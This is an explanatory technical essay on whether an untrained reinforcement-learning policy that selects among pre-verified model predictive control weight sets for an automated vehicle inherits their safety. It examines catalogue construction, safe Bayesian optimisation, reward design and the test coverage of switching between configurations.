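# Can an untrained driving policy inherit safety from the controllers it chooses between?

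## The claim and the parts it refers to

A motion controller is the part of an automated vehicle that turns a planned path and speed into steering, acceleration and braking. Gadgil and Tomar (2026), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*, describe the usual arrangement as four modules in sequence: perception detects the surroundings, localisation works out where the car is, planning draws a trajectory, and control makes the car follow it. The controller does not choose the route or decide whether to stop for a cyclist. It receives a reference (positions, headings and speeds for the next few seconds) and an estimate of the car's present state, and it has to keep the car close to the reference without exceeding the limits of the tyres, steering and brakes.

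Some recent controllers have a learned component that changes their settings while the car drives. A group at the Technical University of Munich built one whose learned component can choose only from a list of settings that the group had optimised and checked beforehand. The group reasons that because every setting on the list is safe, the car is safe even before the component has learned anything. Whether that follows depends on what the settings do, what the learning changes, and what "safe" means.

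### One control step

The Munich design is based on model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller measures the car's current state and uses a mathematical model to predict how the car would move under different sequences of inputs. An optimiser searches for the sequence that minimises an objective function while respecting constraints, such as limits on steering angle and acceleration. The controller applies only the first input of that sequence. At the next step, it measures the state again and solves a new problem with the prediction window moved slightly forward. This replanning lets the controller correct for errors in its predictions.

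Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, applied this to a simulated Volkswagen T7, a full-size research vehicle. Their controller plans 3.04 seconds ahead in steps of 0.08 seconds and solves a new problem every 0.02 seconds, so the car follows only a very small part of each plan before the next replaces it. They refer to an earlier paper by Zarrouki, Wang and Betz, *A Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with an Uncertainty Propagation Horizon* (2023), for the full formulation, which models the car as a nonlinear single-track vehicle by merging the two wheels of each axle into one in the middle.

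The cost that the optimiser minimises is a weighted sum of squares. Leaving out the term for the end of the horizon, each instant of the prediction contributes

½ [ q_pos (Δx² + Δy²) + q_ψ Δψ² + q_v Δv² + r_j j² + r_ω ω² ]

where Δx and Δy are the deviations from the reference position, Δψ the deviation in heading and Δv the deviation in speed. The last two terms penalise control effort: j is the jerk, the rate at which the forward acceleration changes, and ω is the steering rate. The six factors in front of the squares take five different values, because the two position errors share one. These are the cost weights. Only their proportions count, since multiplying the whole cost by ten leaves the best sequence where it was. A large q_v relative to q_pos yields a car that holds its speed and tolerates some drift from the line, and a large r_ω yields calm steering that answers late.

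Straights and curves call for different relative weights. On a straight, the car stays near its line under almost any reasonable weights, so strict speed tracking does little harm. In a bend, the tyres must supply both sideways force and braking or driving force from the same limited grip, so a controller that tracks the reference speed strictly has less grip left for holding the line. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) adds braking zones, where stable deceleration matters most, and corner exits, where traction matters most. A single static set of weights has to compromise across all of these.

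The simulations support this. Among the fixed sets that Zarrouki and colleagues compared in 2024 on the Monteblanco racetrack, the one with the best lateral tracking had the worst speed tracking, and the one with the smallest speed deviations had the largest lateral deviations. In their 2026 experiments on a simulated lap of Monza, mean lateral error was 0.167 metres with fixed weights tuned by a human expert and 0.035 metres with a learned policy that varied the weights. Mean speed error fell from 0.40 to 0.14 metres per second, while peak jerk rose from about 16 to 27 metres per second cubed. Some of that gap may be due to better tuning rather than to varying the weights, because the expert's set had not gone through the same optimisation. The 2024 comparison better isolates the effect of varying the weights, because the trained policy balanced the two errors better than any single set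 it could choose.

### A policy that chooses the weights

Gain scheduling, which Gadgil and Tomar describe, can change an MPC's settings during driving without learning. It uses a lookup table to map a measured quantity, such as speed, to one of several precomputed controllers. The Munich design keeps the precomputed settings but replaces the table with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

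A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. In this design, an action is a whole number that identifies one configuration, which is a complete set of controller parameters made up of the cost weights and the penalties for breaking constraints. The reward is a score for what happened after the action, and here it rises as the lateral and speed errors shrink. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected total of future rewards. By convention, these parameters start at random values, and an untrained policy is a network that still has those values.

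A network with random parameters still computes the same preferences each time it is given the same situation, however arbitrary those preferences are, and it may never choose some of the options. In the 2024 test, the untrained policy used only part of the list. Training introduces real chance, because the algorithm has to try actions whose value is still unknown. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated pole-balancing task to show how such exploration can make performance worse before it gets better.

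Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic", so any safety the car has must come from elsewhere in the design. This makes a selector look attractive, meaning a learned policy that picks a configuration and never commands steering or braking itself. Zarrouki and colleagues restrict the selector to a catalogue of 26 configurations, numbered 0 to 25, because a policy that could output any weights might output some for which the optimiser finds no solution. Every 1.6 seconds the selector picks one configuration, which governs the next 80 control steps.

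### The inheritance claim

Zarrouki and colleagues claim in their abstract that even an untrained agent "guarantees a safe and optimal performance". In the body of the paper, they argue that each of the agent's actions is safe because the agent learns only which catalogue entry to use and when, not the weights themselves, and each entry is valid for safe operation everywhere. They explain that this means "for an MPC with static weights". They rely on this argument enough to leave special penalties for dangerous behaviour out of the reward.

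The inheritance claim is that if every configuration is safe alone, any sequence of selections is safe too. This is intuitively plausible because switching changes the cost but not the car model or the physical limits, so the optimiser has to search for a plan within the same limits whichever configuration is active. On this view, the selector only decides how the car drives within those limits and cannot change them.

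Testing a configuration with static weights covers only the situations into which that configuration steers the car. Suppose one configuration lets the car run a little wide because it would have brought the car back gently over the next three seconds. After 1.6 seconds, another configuration takes over at a speed and position it would never have produced by itself. Its own tests don't cover that starting point, so they don't show that it will cope, although it may.

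Written out, the argument needs four premises.

1. Each configuration in the catalogue is safe when it runs alone.
2. Switching between configurations preserves safety.
3. The model represents the vehicle.
4. The tested conditions represent the road.

These premises imply that the vehicle is safe on the road under any selector. The catalogue was built to satisfy the premise about single configurations, through an offline search that rejected settings that broke the controller's constraints or let the car stray too far. The abstract does not mention the switching premise, but the argument is invalid without it, because even if every constant sequence is safe, a sequence that switches between configurations may not be.

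The premise about the model covers both the model inside the controller and the model that simulates the car. Gadgil and Tomar list tyre slip, suspension effects, drivetrain losses, wind and road gradient among the things that models often omit. The catalogue also depends on the prediction model's parameters, since changing them calls for new cost weights, as Zarrouki and colleagues note. The 2024 evaluations tested only racetrack conditions, with a precomputed racing line as the reference, and driving on a public road involves many more conditions.

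Any of the four could fail without leading to an accident, because a car can be safe by luck or for a reason that nobody has written down. But then its safety does not come from the catalogue, so the designer cannot cite the catalogue as the reason to trust an arbitrary selector.

### Every sequence, trained or not

The inheritance claim does not depend on what is inside the selector. If it is true, it holds before, during and after training, and equally for a broken or tampered-with network. The worst case would be a selector that looks for harmful sequences. A random network has no tendency to do that, so "even an untrained agent" does not describe the extreme case. Training moves the policy towards higher reward, which does not necessarily make it safer. A reward made of tracking errors could favour a sequence that tracks well for a minute and ends badly, provided that such a sequence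 exists and the bad ending never appears in the simulation.

Each evaluation in the 2024 paper lasted 110 seconds, long enough for about 68 selections. With a catalogue of 26 configurations, that allows 26 to the power of 68 possible sequences, more than 10⁹⁶, and only 26 of them never switch. One untrained network on one lap produces one sequence. If the car had left the track, that run would have refuted the claim, but a run that goes well is only one favourable case. The network also used only part of the catalogue, so many of the possible changes between configurations were untried. Repeating the run with hundreds of randomly initialised networks would give useful evidence of how untrained networks usually behave, but that is much weaker than a guarantee.

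### Three meanings of "safe"

Control engineers mostly use "safe" to mean that the system keeps its constraints. Schoellig and colleagues stress that it must keep them over time. A car can be inside all its limits now and already be unable to stay inside them, for example when it approaches a bend too fast to brake. Safety in this sense requires an invariant set, a set of states within the limits that the controlled car cannot leave. This definition applies to strict constraints, but many controllers soften them. A softened constraint lets a quantity exceed its limit by some amount, called the slack, and the optimiser adds a penalty for the slack to the function it minimises. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, which have no false optima, a large enough linear penalty makes the softened version give the same answer as the strict one whenever the strict one has an answer.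 A nonlinear vehicle model does not generally produce a convex problem. Zarrouki and colleagues use softened constraints, and each of their configurations sets the two slack penalties along with its other parameters. The car can therefore cross the fence in the intuition above, with a penalty that may differ from one catalogue entry to the next.

A controlled system is stable if a small disturbance causes only a small deviation, and asymptotically stable if the deviation also dies away. For a car, this roughly means that it returns to its reference after a gust of wind. A car can have either stability or safety without the other. For example, a car that weaves forever within its lane satisfies the lane constraint but never settles, while a car that crosses the centre line on its way back to the reference may still be stable.

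Passengers, cyclists and the authorities care about a third criterion, whether anyone gets hurt. A controller can satisfy every constraint and converge quickly on a trajectory that leads into a stopped lorry because the planner failed to detect it. A car may also exceed an acceleration limit for a tenth of a second without consequence.

The 2024 paper switches between these senses and adds something like a fourth. Its check on the catalogue concerns constraints, while its evidence about the untrained selector concerns tracking errors, which resembled those of an expert-tuned controller and of a fixed compromise from the catalogue. Zarrouki and colleagues take this resemblance as proof that the learning is safe. Small tracking errors on a lap make a gross failure on that lap unlikely, but they do not identify a set of states that the car cannot leave.

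### Theorem, test and approval

Each sense of the word can have a different kind of support. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. The standard theorem for stability, Lyapunov's direct method, requires an energy-like function of the state that is smallest at the target and decreases at every step throughout some region. Such a function guarantees that the system will settle from any starting point close enough to the target, including untested ones. The guarantee depends on the assumptions, which usually include a model of the car. A test needs no such function and can use the real car, but its result covers only the runs that took place and whatever one can reasonably infer from them.

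An approval is an authority's decision, based on evidence, about whether to permit a stated vehicle for a stated use. The authority also weighs matters that neither a proof nor a test covers, such as who is responsible for later changes to the software.

The 2024 abstract uses the word "guarantees", which implies a theorem. The paper supports the claim with simulation runs, and its conclusion describes them more modestly as affirming a hypothesis. Of the four premises, the one about switching is the most promising candidate for a theorem, because it can be stated entirely within a model. No proof can establish that the model matches a particular Volkswagen on a wet road; that requires measurements on the car.

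## How the catalogue is built and what its entries have been shown to satisfy

The premise that each configuration is safe on its own depends on the search that produced the catalogue. In the abstract of the published conference version, Zarrouki and colleagues divide their method into a "safety-critical" offline search and "performance-driven" reinforcement learning. The evidence for safety should therefore come from the offline search, which ends before anyone trains a selector.

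### Seven parameters, two scores and two conditions

A configuration is a list of seven numbers:

θ = [ q_pos, q_ψ, q_v, r_j, r_ω, L₁, L₂ ]

The first five parameters are the cost weights, and L₁ and L₂ are the slack penalties. L₁ multiplies the slack and L₂ multiplies its square, so L₂ matters more as the slack grows. Each parameter has a lower and an upper bound.

To assess a configuration, the simulator drives the car with θ held constant and returns two scores, both of which the search tries to make small:

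J₀(θ) = max(e₀, e₁, …, e_N)

J₁(θ) = √[ (1/N) Σ (v_k − v_ref,k)² ]

Here e_k is the car's lateral distance from the reference at step k, v_k is its speed and v_ref,k is the reference speed. J₀ depends only on the worst moment of the run. J₁ averages over the whole run, so a short but serious error can have little effect on it. If a car matched the reference speed throughout a 110-second run except for one second at 5 metres per second too fast, J₁ would be only 0.48 metres per second. If that second came just before a bend, the consequences would probably show in J₀ but not in J₁.

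However badly a configuration scores, Zarrouki and colleagues disqualify it only if its run violates the MPC's constraints, such as the limit on combined lateral and longitudinal acceleration, or its lateral deviation ever exceeds a maximum, e_lat,max. The first condition makes the search stricter than the controller, because the search counts any use of the slack as a failure. The paper gives no value for e_lat,max, so a pass doesn't show whether the vehicle would stay in its lane. A limit of 30 centimetres would keep a van within most traffic lanes, but a limit of three metres would not.

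### How the search picks the next run

Every assessment requires a simulation, so Zarrouki and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a fast statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next run. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for any untried configuration. The standard deviation is small near configurations that have already run and grows with distance from them. The search uses three of these models. Two predict the scores J₀ and J₁, and the third predicts the probability that a configuration is feasible, meaning that it meets both conditions. The third model learns this from the runs that failed or crashed.

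With two scores there is usually no single best configuration. One can picture each configuration as a point on a chart with J₀ on one axis and J₁ on the other. The best points so far, together with a fixed reference point at the bad end of both axes, enclose an area. The expected hypervolume improvement, α_EHVI, is the amount by which the model expects a new run to enlarge that area. The search multiplies it by a weight for feasibility and runs the configuration with the highest product:

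α(θ) = α_EHVI(θ) · min( μ(θ)^k + ε σ(θ), 1 )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feasibility estimate. The authors set k to 1. They give ε as 0.8 in the text and 0.9 in their table of settings, a discrepancy that hardly affects the argument. With ε at 0.8, a configuration with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.7, while one with the same mean and σ = 0.1 gets only 0.38. The search is therefore drawn towards configurations whose feasibility it knows little about, including some that will probably fail. This makes sense in a simulator, where a crash costs a little computing time and improves the feasibility model.

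The search began with 50 random configurations and continued with 400 guided ones, in batches of five. A total of 450 is small for seven parameters, since a grid with only three values for each would need 2,187 runs. A sparse search does not by itself make the catalogue unsafe, because untried configurations don't affect its safety if every entry is one that ran and passed.

Zarrouki and colleagues wanted specialists for different parts of a track, so they divided the training tracks into straight and curved segments and ran a search for each type in parallel. Each search scored configurations on its own type of segment, and candidates came alternately from the two searches. The searches shared feasibility information, so a configuration that failed on curves was rejected even if it was excellent on straights. The two conditions are therefore called "global", meaning that they cover both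 types of segment, not every state the car could be in.

The paper does not specify whether the simulated car drove whole laps, which were then divided for scoring, or separate pieces of track. Whole laps would be better evidence because they include the moment when the car enters a bend while still using a configuration meant for straights.

### From the fronts to 26 entries

A configuration belongs to the Pareto front if no other configuration is at least as good on both scores and better on one. In an invented example, configuration A has a lateral deviation of 0.10 metres and a speed error of 0.50 metres per second, B has 0.30 and 0.20, and C has 0.35 and 0.40. C is not on the front because B beats it on both scores. A and B are both on the front because A has the smaller lateral deviation and B has the smaller speed error.

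The searches produced dense fronts with many near-duplicates, which could bias the learning towards the most common behaviour. To thin them out, Zarrouki and colleagues first kept the configuration with the lowest value of each score. They then grouped the rest with k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to its group's average, called the centre. They added each group's centre to the catalogue. In the catalogue, sets 0 to 10 suit straights, 15 to 25 suit curves, and 11 to 14 are compromises.

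A k-means centre is the average of its group and is usually not one of the points in it. If the catalogue stores these averages, most of its entries are configurations that the search never ran. With two scores, the first step supplies two entries per front, so 24 of the 26 entries are centres if the two fronts were pooled before being reduced, and 22 if they were reduced separately.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the catalogue's entries are actual members of the front or averages of several members. It says the reduction uses distances "in the objective space", where a centre would be a pair of average errors, not a list of seven parameters. Getting a usable configuration from such a centre would require picking an actual member near it or averaging the members' parameters. The paper also calls the result a "representative subset" of the front, which suggests actual members, but its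 pseudocode treats the points as parameter lists and adds the centres directly. It describes no further run to check the centres after clustering.

Averaging configurations that each passed can produce one that fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller drives without weaving only if its steering-rate weight is at least the square root of its position weight, with everything else held constant. A controller with position weight 1 and steering-rate weight 1 just passes, as does one with weights 9 and 3. Their average has weights 5 and 2, which fails because the square root of 5 is about 2.24. Averaging configurations with very similar parameters is less risky, but configurations with similar errors can have quite different parameters.

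Some of the later tests reduce this worry. Zarrouki and colleagues repeated their Monteblanco comparison with fixed sets on the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, which neither the search nor the training had used. At least some sets from the front therefore completed both evaluations with constant weights. They report tracking errors for these sets but no count of constraint violations. Running all 26 entries with constant weights for 110 seconds each would take about 48 minutes of simulated driving and would show whether each one passes on that track, however it was obtained.

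### What a pass is worth

Pareto optimality is not evidence of safety. Suppose the invented examples above included a fourth configuration, D, with a speed error of 0.05 metres per second and a lateral deviation of six metres. D may well leave the track, but it is still on the Pareto front because no other configuration has such a small speed error, and only the feasibility conditions can remove it.

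The catalogue always includes the member of the front that comes closest to the lateral limit. With two scores, the configuration with the smallest speed error on a front must also have the largest lateral deviation, because otherwise it would beat some other member on both scores. The reduction always keeps this configuration. It may still be well within the limit, but nobody can tell how far without a value for e_lat,max.

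The premise therefore rests on a limited number of simulated runs with constant weights. These runs were probably demanding. The racing lines used for training exploit the full acceleration and speed (up to 37.5 metres per second) that the vehicle's interface allows, so a configuration that copes with them provides some evidence that it can drive near the limits. But the runs lack variety. The paper mentions no gusts, displaced starting positions or changes in grip in the offline search.

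If conditions varied at random from run to run, a configuration that passed once could still have a failure probability of up to 95 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that bound to one per cent would take about 300 passes in a row under randomly varied conditions. Repeating the same simulation 300 times doesn't count, because an identical run gives no new information. The calculation also assumes that the simulator behaves like the vehicle.

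### Tuning with a stated probability of staying safe

Engineers who tune a controller on a real machine can't treat crashes as useful data. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of search. Constrained Bayesian optimisation allows failures while searching for a good configuration that meets the constraints, whereas safe Bayesian optimisation must avoid failures in every run. The Munich search is constrained. Its assurance for an entry comes from that entry's own run, and it gives no probability for anything else.

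The standard safe method is SafeOpt. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, applied it to a small four-rotor aircraft, and the Munich group cites their work. They defined safety as a minimum level of performance over a run of finite length. The engineer supplies a controller that is already safe, even if it flies badly. A Gaussian process then predicts the performance of other settings, and the algorithm treats a setting as safe only if

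μ(θ) − β σ(θ) ≥ J_min

where J_min is the minimum performance and β determines how cautious the algorithm is. Among the settings that pass, it looks at those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set, and runs the one with the most uncertain performance. The algorithm repeats this after every flight, so the safe set grows outwards from the initial controller.

The main difference is that SafeOpt subtracts uncertainty, while the Munich rule adds it to the feasibility estimate. High uncertainty therefore makes a configuration more attractive under the Munich rule but off limits under SafeOpt.

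Performance is a poor substitute for safety, since a controller with very strong reactions can have a low average error and still overshoot. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore gave each safety requirement its own function g_i(θ), which must not fall below zero. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g_i(θ_n) ≥ 0 for every constraint i and every run n

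The engineer chooses δ. Setting δ = 0.05 means there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any run in the whole sequence breaks any constraint, which is a much stronger guarantee than a 5 per cent chance per run.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The set of candidate settings must be finite, and at least one must be safe from the start. The measurement noise must rarely produce extreme values. The unknown functions must also be smooth in a precise sense: their size in the mathematical space that belongs to the Gaussian process, the RKHS norm, must not exceed a known number B. The width of the safety margin follows from these quantities:

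√β_n = B + 4s √( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) )

In this paper, √β_n takes the place of β in the condition above. The symbol s describes the noise, and γ measures the most that the runs so far could have revealed. The margin must be wider if the function is rougher, the noise is greater or δ is smaller.

The weak point is B, because hardly anyone knows the RKHS norm of a function that maps controller settings to lateral deviation. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations they knew of replaced the formula with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. The 2015 quadrotor tests used 2. Two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution, but that figure is for a single point, and SafeOpt needs the band to contain the function everywhere and after every measurement.

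Fiedler and colleagues generated an artificial test function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with the value 2. In 2,862 of those runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. A different function could give a much better or worse result, so the 29 per cent failure rate can't be taken as typical of controller tuning. But the test shows that the shortcut can lead to unsafe trials in practice as well as void the guarantee in theory, and the quadrotor's clean record doesn't rule that out for other machines.

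The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose bases safety on a quantity that engineers can interpret more easily. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the safety function can change per unit of change in the settings, and a bound E on the measurement error. If a run at θ gives a measured margin y, the true margin there is at least y − E. At another setting θ′ it is at least

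y − E − L ‖θ − θ′‖

If this number is not negative, θ′ is safe. No probability is involved, provided that L and E are correct.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended the method to several constraints and used it to tune the three-parameter steering controller of a real Opel Astra. They ran the car on a closed track at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights, and it had to stay within two metres of its line. In a disturbance test on a straight, the software treated the car as if it were one metre off its line, and the turning rate during the correction had to stay below 0.2 radians per second.

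Menn and colleagues first tuned a single parameter over 15 runs and improved the tracking score by 70 per cent. They then tuned all three over 13 runs and gained about 28 per cent more. No run broke either limit. They acknowledge that assumptions of this kind can't usually be proven. The guarantee depends on their Lipschitz constants, which they estimated from expert knowledge and simulation. Still, the tests used a real car, and an earlier attempt at safe tuning on a race car, by Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann in 2019, had led to some violations with only one parameter.

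The disturbance test would be a useful addition to the Munich search because it makes the controller respond to an error it did not cause, which is closer to what happens when one configuration takes over from another. One offset on one straight would still cover very little of what a handover could involve.

A Lipschitz bound would also help with the cluster centres, because it supports conclusions about settings that were never run. However, the number of runs needed to cover the full range of settings rises steeply with the number of parameters. In their simulations, Menn and colleagues scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used L = 10 and E = 0.1 for the two-metre limit. A run with a maximum error of half a metre has a margin of 1.5 metres, so every setting within a distance of 0.14 must also meet that limit. Covering the full range would take at least 87 such runs for three parameters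 and about 200,000 for seven. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) addresses the same difficulty for controllers with several coupled parts, and its method needed fewer hardware trials on an electric motor than earlier safe methods did. For a catalogue of 26 entries in a simulator, it is much easier to run every entry.

That option disappears when the list is no longer finite. In their September 2026 design, Zarrouki and colleagues let the policy output the weights directly, as continuous values. A scaled tanh function keeps each one between two limits:

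θ = ½(θ_max − θ_min) tanh(q) + ½(θ_max + θ_min)

where q is the network's raw output. The designers set the limits from their knowledge of the problem. The limits keep the weights positive and of reasonable size, which protects the optimiser from badly posed problems, but they put no bound on how far the car strays from its line. Nobody can test every point in such a range. To claim that each available configuration is safe alone, the designers would need a justified step from tested settings to untested ones, or an argument for safety that holds whatever the weights are.

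## What the selector does and what the untrained test measured

The selector in Zarrouki and colleagues' 2024 design chooses from a finite catalogue using three kinds of input: the car's current speed, the lateral and speed errors since the last choice, and a preview of the next 3.04 seconds of the reference. The preview gives the reference speed and the reference yaw rate, which is how quickly the car's heading should turn. A high speed with almost no yaw rate indicates a straight, and a growing yaw rate indicates a bend ahead.

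Every 1.6 seconds, the software runs these inputs through the network once and loads the chosen configuration into the MPC. At its top speed of 37.5 metres per second, the research vehicle travels 60 metres between choices and the preview reaches 114 metres ahead. The selector can therefore prepare for an upcoming bend, but it can't correct a poor choice until the next switching time.

The inputs the paper lists do not include the current configuration. If the car has the same speed, recent errors and road ahead under two different configurations, the network produces the same output for both. It is therefore unlikely to learn that configuration 7 is a bad choice after configuration 20 but a good one after configuration 12.

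### From continuous weights to a list

An earlier controller, which Zarrouki published with other colleagues in 2021, used a network to set the weights directly as continuous values instead of choosing them from a catalogue. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, kept each weight between two bounds. Zarrouki and colleagues (2026) note that the earlier controller also lacked a preview, so it could respond only to the car's present state and recent errors.

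Bounds on individual weights do not prevent bad combinations. If each weight can lie anywhere between 1 and 100, the ratio of the speed weight to the position weight can be anything from 0.01 to 100. A network exploring this range during training will try combinations that no engineer would choose, so Zarrouki and colleagues replaced the continuous weights with a catalogue in 2024.

Each of the catalogue's 26 configurations fixes all seven parameters together. Whatever the network outputs, the MPC receives one of these configurations, never a negative weight or an extreme ratio generated by the network. This is an advantage over the 2021 design, and it requires no training. But the network can still choose configurations in any order.

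### A reward for tracking

Zarrouki and colleagues wanted a reward that the selector could not exploit. If a reward counted only lateral deviation, a car could score perfectly by standing still on its line. A reward that simply added a lateral score to a speed score would still give a stationary car half the marks. They therefore used a Gaussian function of both errors, as in the 2021 design:

R = exp( − e_lat² / 2σ_lat² − e_vel² / 2σ_vel² )

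Here e_lat and e_vel are the root-mean-square lateral and speed errors over the 80 control steps since the last choice. The spreads σ_lat and σ_vel are 0.1 metres and 0.5 metres per second. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, a large error of either kind pulls the whole reward down. The paper also caps the errors, at 0.4 metres and 1 metre per second. With errors and spreads on the same scale, the reward takes these values:

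| Lateral error | Speed error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.87 |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 m or more | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 1 m/s or more | 0.14 |

A car standing still on its line earns 0.14 per choice, far less than one that drives well, so the function does what its designers wanted. But it is a crude measure of danger. The cap gives a car 40 centimetres off its line the same reward as a car in the barrier. Averaging also hides short errors. A car that runs 0.4 metres wide for 0.4 seconds and spends the other 1.2 seconds on its line has a root-mean-square error of only 0.2 metres. The reward is never negative, so the selector's only penalty for leaving the track is the loss of the rewards it would have collected afterwards.

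The selector also gives little weight to distant consequences. Training multiplies each future reward by 0.8 for every choice in between, so a reward 16 seconds ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

### The training run

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the network assigns a probability to each of the 26 configurations, and the software samples one from these probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes a choice more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the probability of a choice by more than 20 per cent in one update, which limits how far one unusually good batch of experience can shift the policy.

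Training took 1.5 million steps and about 180 minutes, with 16 simulations running in parallel on one desktop processor. The simulated cars drove on two circuits, Monteblanco and Modena, and started each episode at a random position. In the paper, each step between updates is one selection. If the 1.5 million training steps are also selections, they amount to about 28 days of simulated driving.

Training updated the network after every 512 selections in each simulation, about 183 times in all. Each version controlled the simulated car for a while, so the claim that the policy inherits safety from its controllers has to cover every version. The intermediate versions would matter for a real car if learning continued on the road.

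### How other selectors deal with safety

The 2024 reward has no term for constraints because the catalogue is supposed to ensure that the car meets them. *Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Look-ahead Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zarrouki, Wang and Betz, 2023) instead includes constraints in the reward for the same type of vehicle. Its selector decides how much the controller tightens its constraints to allow for uncertainty, and how far ahead the controller calculates that uncertainty. It chooses from evenly spaced values (21 for the tightening) that no offline search has screened. The reward is −1 if the optimiser finds no solution and 0 if the car breaks a constraint. Otherwise it is positive and depends on the largest lateral error since the last choice. A training episode ends as soon as the optimiser fails.

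Leaving such terms out makes sense if the catalogue already rules out the outcomes they penalise. Otherwise, nothing in the 2024 selector's reward discourages those outcomes, and the reward may even encourage them. The constraints are soft, so some sequence of configurations might let the car follow the racing line more closely by slightly exceeding its acceleration limit, and that sequence would earn a higher tracking reward.

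Two newer designs make more limited claims. Hamadeh, Abdelkarim and colleagues describe an adaptive cruise control with two learned components in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tuning of Adaptive Model Predictive Control*. One component sets two cost weights to continuous values within bounds, and the other chooses how many steps ahead the MPC plans. They rely on the bounds to prevent extreme settings and on slack variables to keep the problem solvable. They state, without proof, that the MPC maintains stability while the learned weights affect its performance.

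In their formulation, the minimum gap to the car in front is a hard constraint, so neither learned component can trade it away for comfort or energy. But this leaves the optimiser without a solution if the car in front brakes so sharply that no permitted braking force preserves the gap, even with slack on the other constraints.

The design closest to the Munich catalogue is a parking controller. In *Automated Parking Systems Using Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Model Predictive Control*, Alawsi (2025) trained a network to choose one of three preset weight sets at every control step. Across five parking scenarios, the controller followed the path about as accurately as one with fixed weights, or more accurately, and steered more smoothly. In two of the scenarios, the car reached its space from six starting points not used in training. Alawsi writes that trial-and-error learning complicates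 formal safety guarantees, and presents the MPC as making the combined behaviour easier to analyse and verify, which is a much weaker claim than a guarantee for an untrained network.

### The Monteblanco and Las Vegas runs

In the main test of the 2024 design, the simulated Volkswagen T7 followed a racing line on Monteblanco for 110 seconds. Zarrouki and colleagues used the same vehicle and line to compare an untrained selector, a trained one, a fixed set of weights that a human expert had tuned, and several fixed sets from the Pareto front, including a compromise between the two errors.

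The untrained selector's errors closely matched those of the compromise set and of the expert's weights. The trained selector did better, especially in lateral deviation. It was comparable to the best lateral set on every lateral measure and to the best speed set on maximum speed deviation. On long straights, the trained selector used configurations intended for straights, and as the track curved, it moved through the compromise configurations to those intended for bends.

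The paper plots the errors without giving their values, but some of its settings indicate their scale. The offline search measured progress against reference points of 0.5 and 0.4 for maximum lateral deviation and 0.75 and 0.9 for speed error, apparently in metres and metres per second. The designers therefore seem to have wanted configurations that kept the car within about half a metre of the line. If the untrained selector performed like one of these, its car was far from leaving the track.

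Monteblanco was a favourable place for the test because it was one of the training circuits. The unseen Las Vegas track was a more independent test, and the trained selector again beat the fixed sets there. Further training on Las Vegas marginally improved its lateral tracking but made its speed tracking slightly worse. A selector trained only on Las Vegas did slightly better overall. These results are good evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to another circuit. But the paper mentions only trained selectors when describing Las Vegas, so the claim about untrained ones depends on Monteblanco alone.

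The paper also doesn't report how many untrained networks its authors tried. It refers to "an untrained RL agent" and describes one pattern of choices, which suggests a single random initialisation.

Zarrouki and colleagues conclude from the match with the compromise set and the expert's weights that the result "proves that our approach ensures a safe RL". In the published abstract, they changed the first version's "experimental results" to the more careful "simulation results" but kept the word "guarantees".

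The match does indicate that the changeovers between configurations in the untrained run were probably harmless, at least as far as tracking errors can show. Suppose one configuration has a lateral error of 0.10 metres and a speed error of 0.50 metres per second, and another has 0.30 and 0.20. If a car spends half its time under each and the changeovers do no harm, its root-mean-square errors are about 0.22 metres and 0.38 metres per second. Switching between two specialised configurations therefore gives errors like those of a compromise between them. Harmful changeovers would add to those errors, and the untrained run had no obvious excess.

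### How many changeovers one run can test

The selector can switch from any of the 26 configurations to any of the other 25, which gives 26 × 25 = 650 ordered switches. The order matters because switching from a cautious configuration to an aggressive one is different from switching back. A 110-second run can include at most 68 of these switches, or about 10 per cent, and only if the selector changes configuration every time and never repeats a switch.

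If the untrained network used only a few configurations, it must have fallen short of that, because five configurations allow only 20 possible switches and eight allow 56. A selector that chose uniformly at random would have used about 24 of the 26 configurations in 68 choices. The untrained network used fewer, so it was probably choosing the configuration it ranked highest each time. Driving with an untrained network is therefore a narrower test than driving with random choices.

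Even the best possible run, with 68 different switches picked at random from the 650 and all of them harmless, could not rule out at the 95 per cent confidence level that as many as 26 of the 650 are harmful.

Covering every pair once would take a little over 17 minutes of simulated driving, because a sequence of 651 choices, at 1.6 seconds each, can include each of the 650 switches exactly once. Alawsi's three weight sets allow only six switches, so a short parking manoeuvre could include them all.

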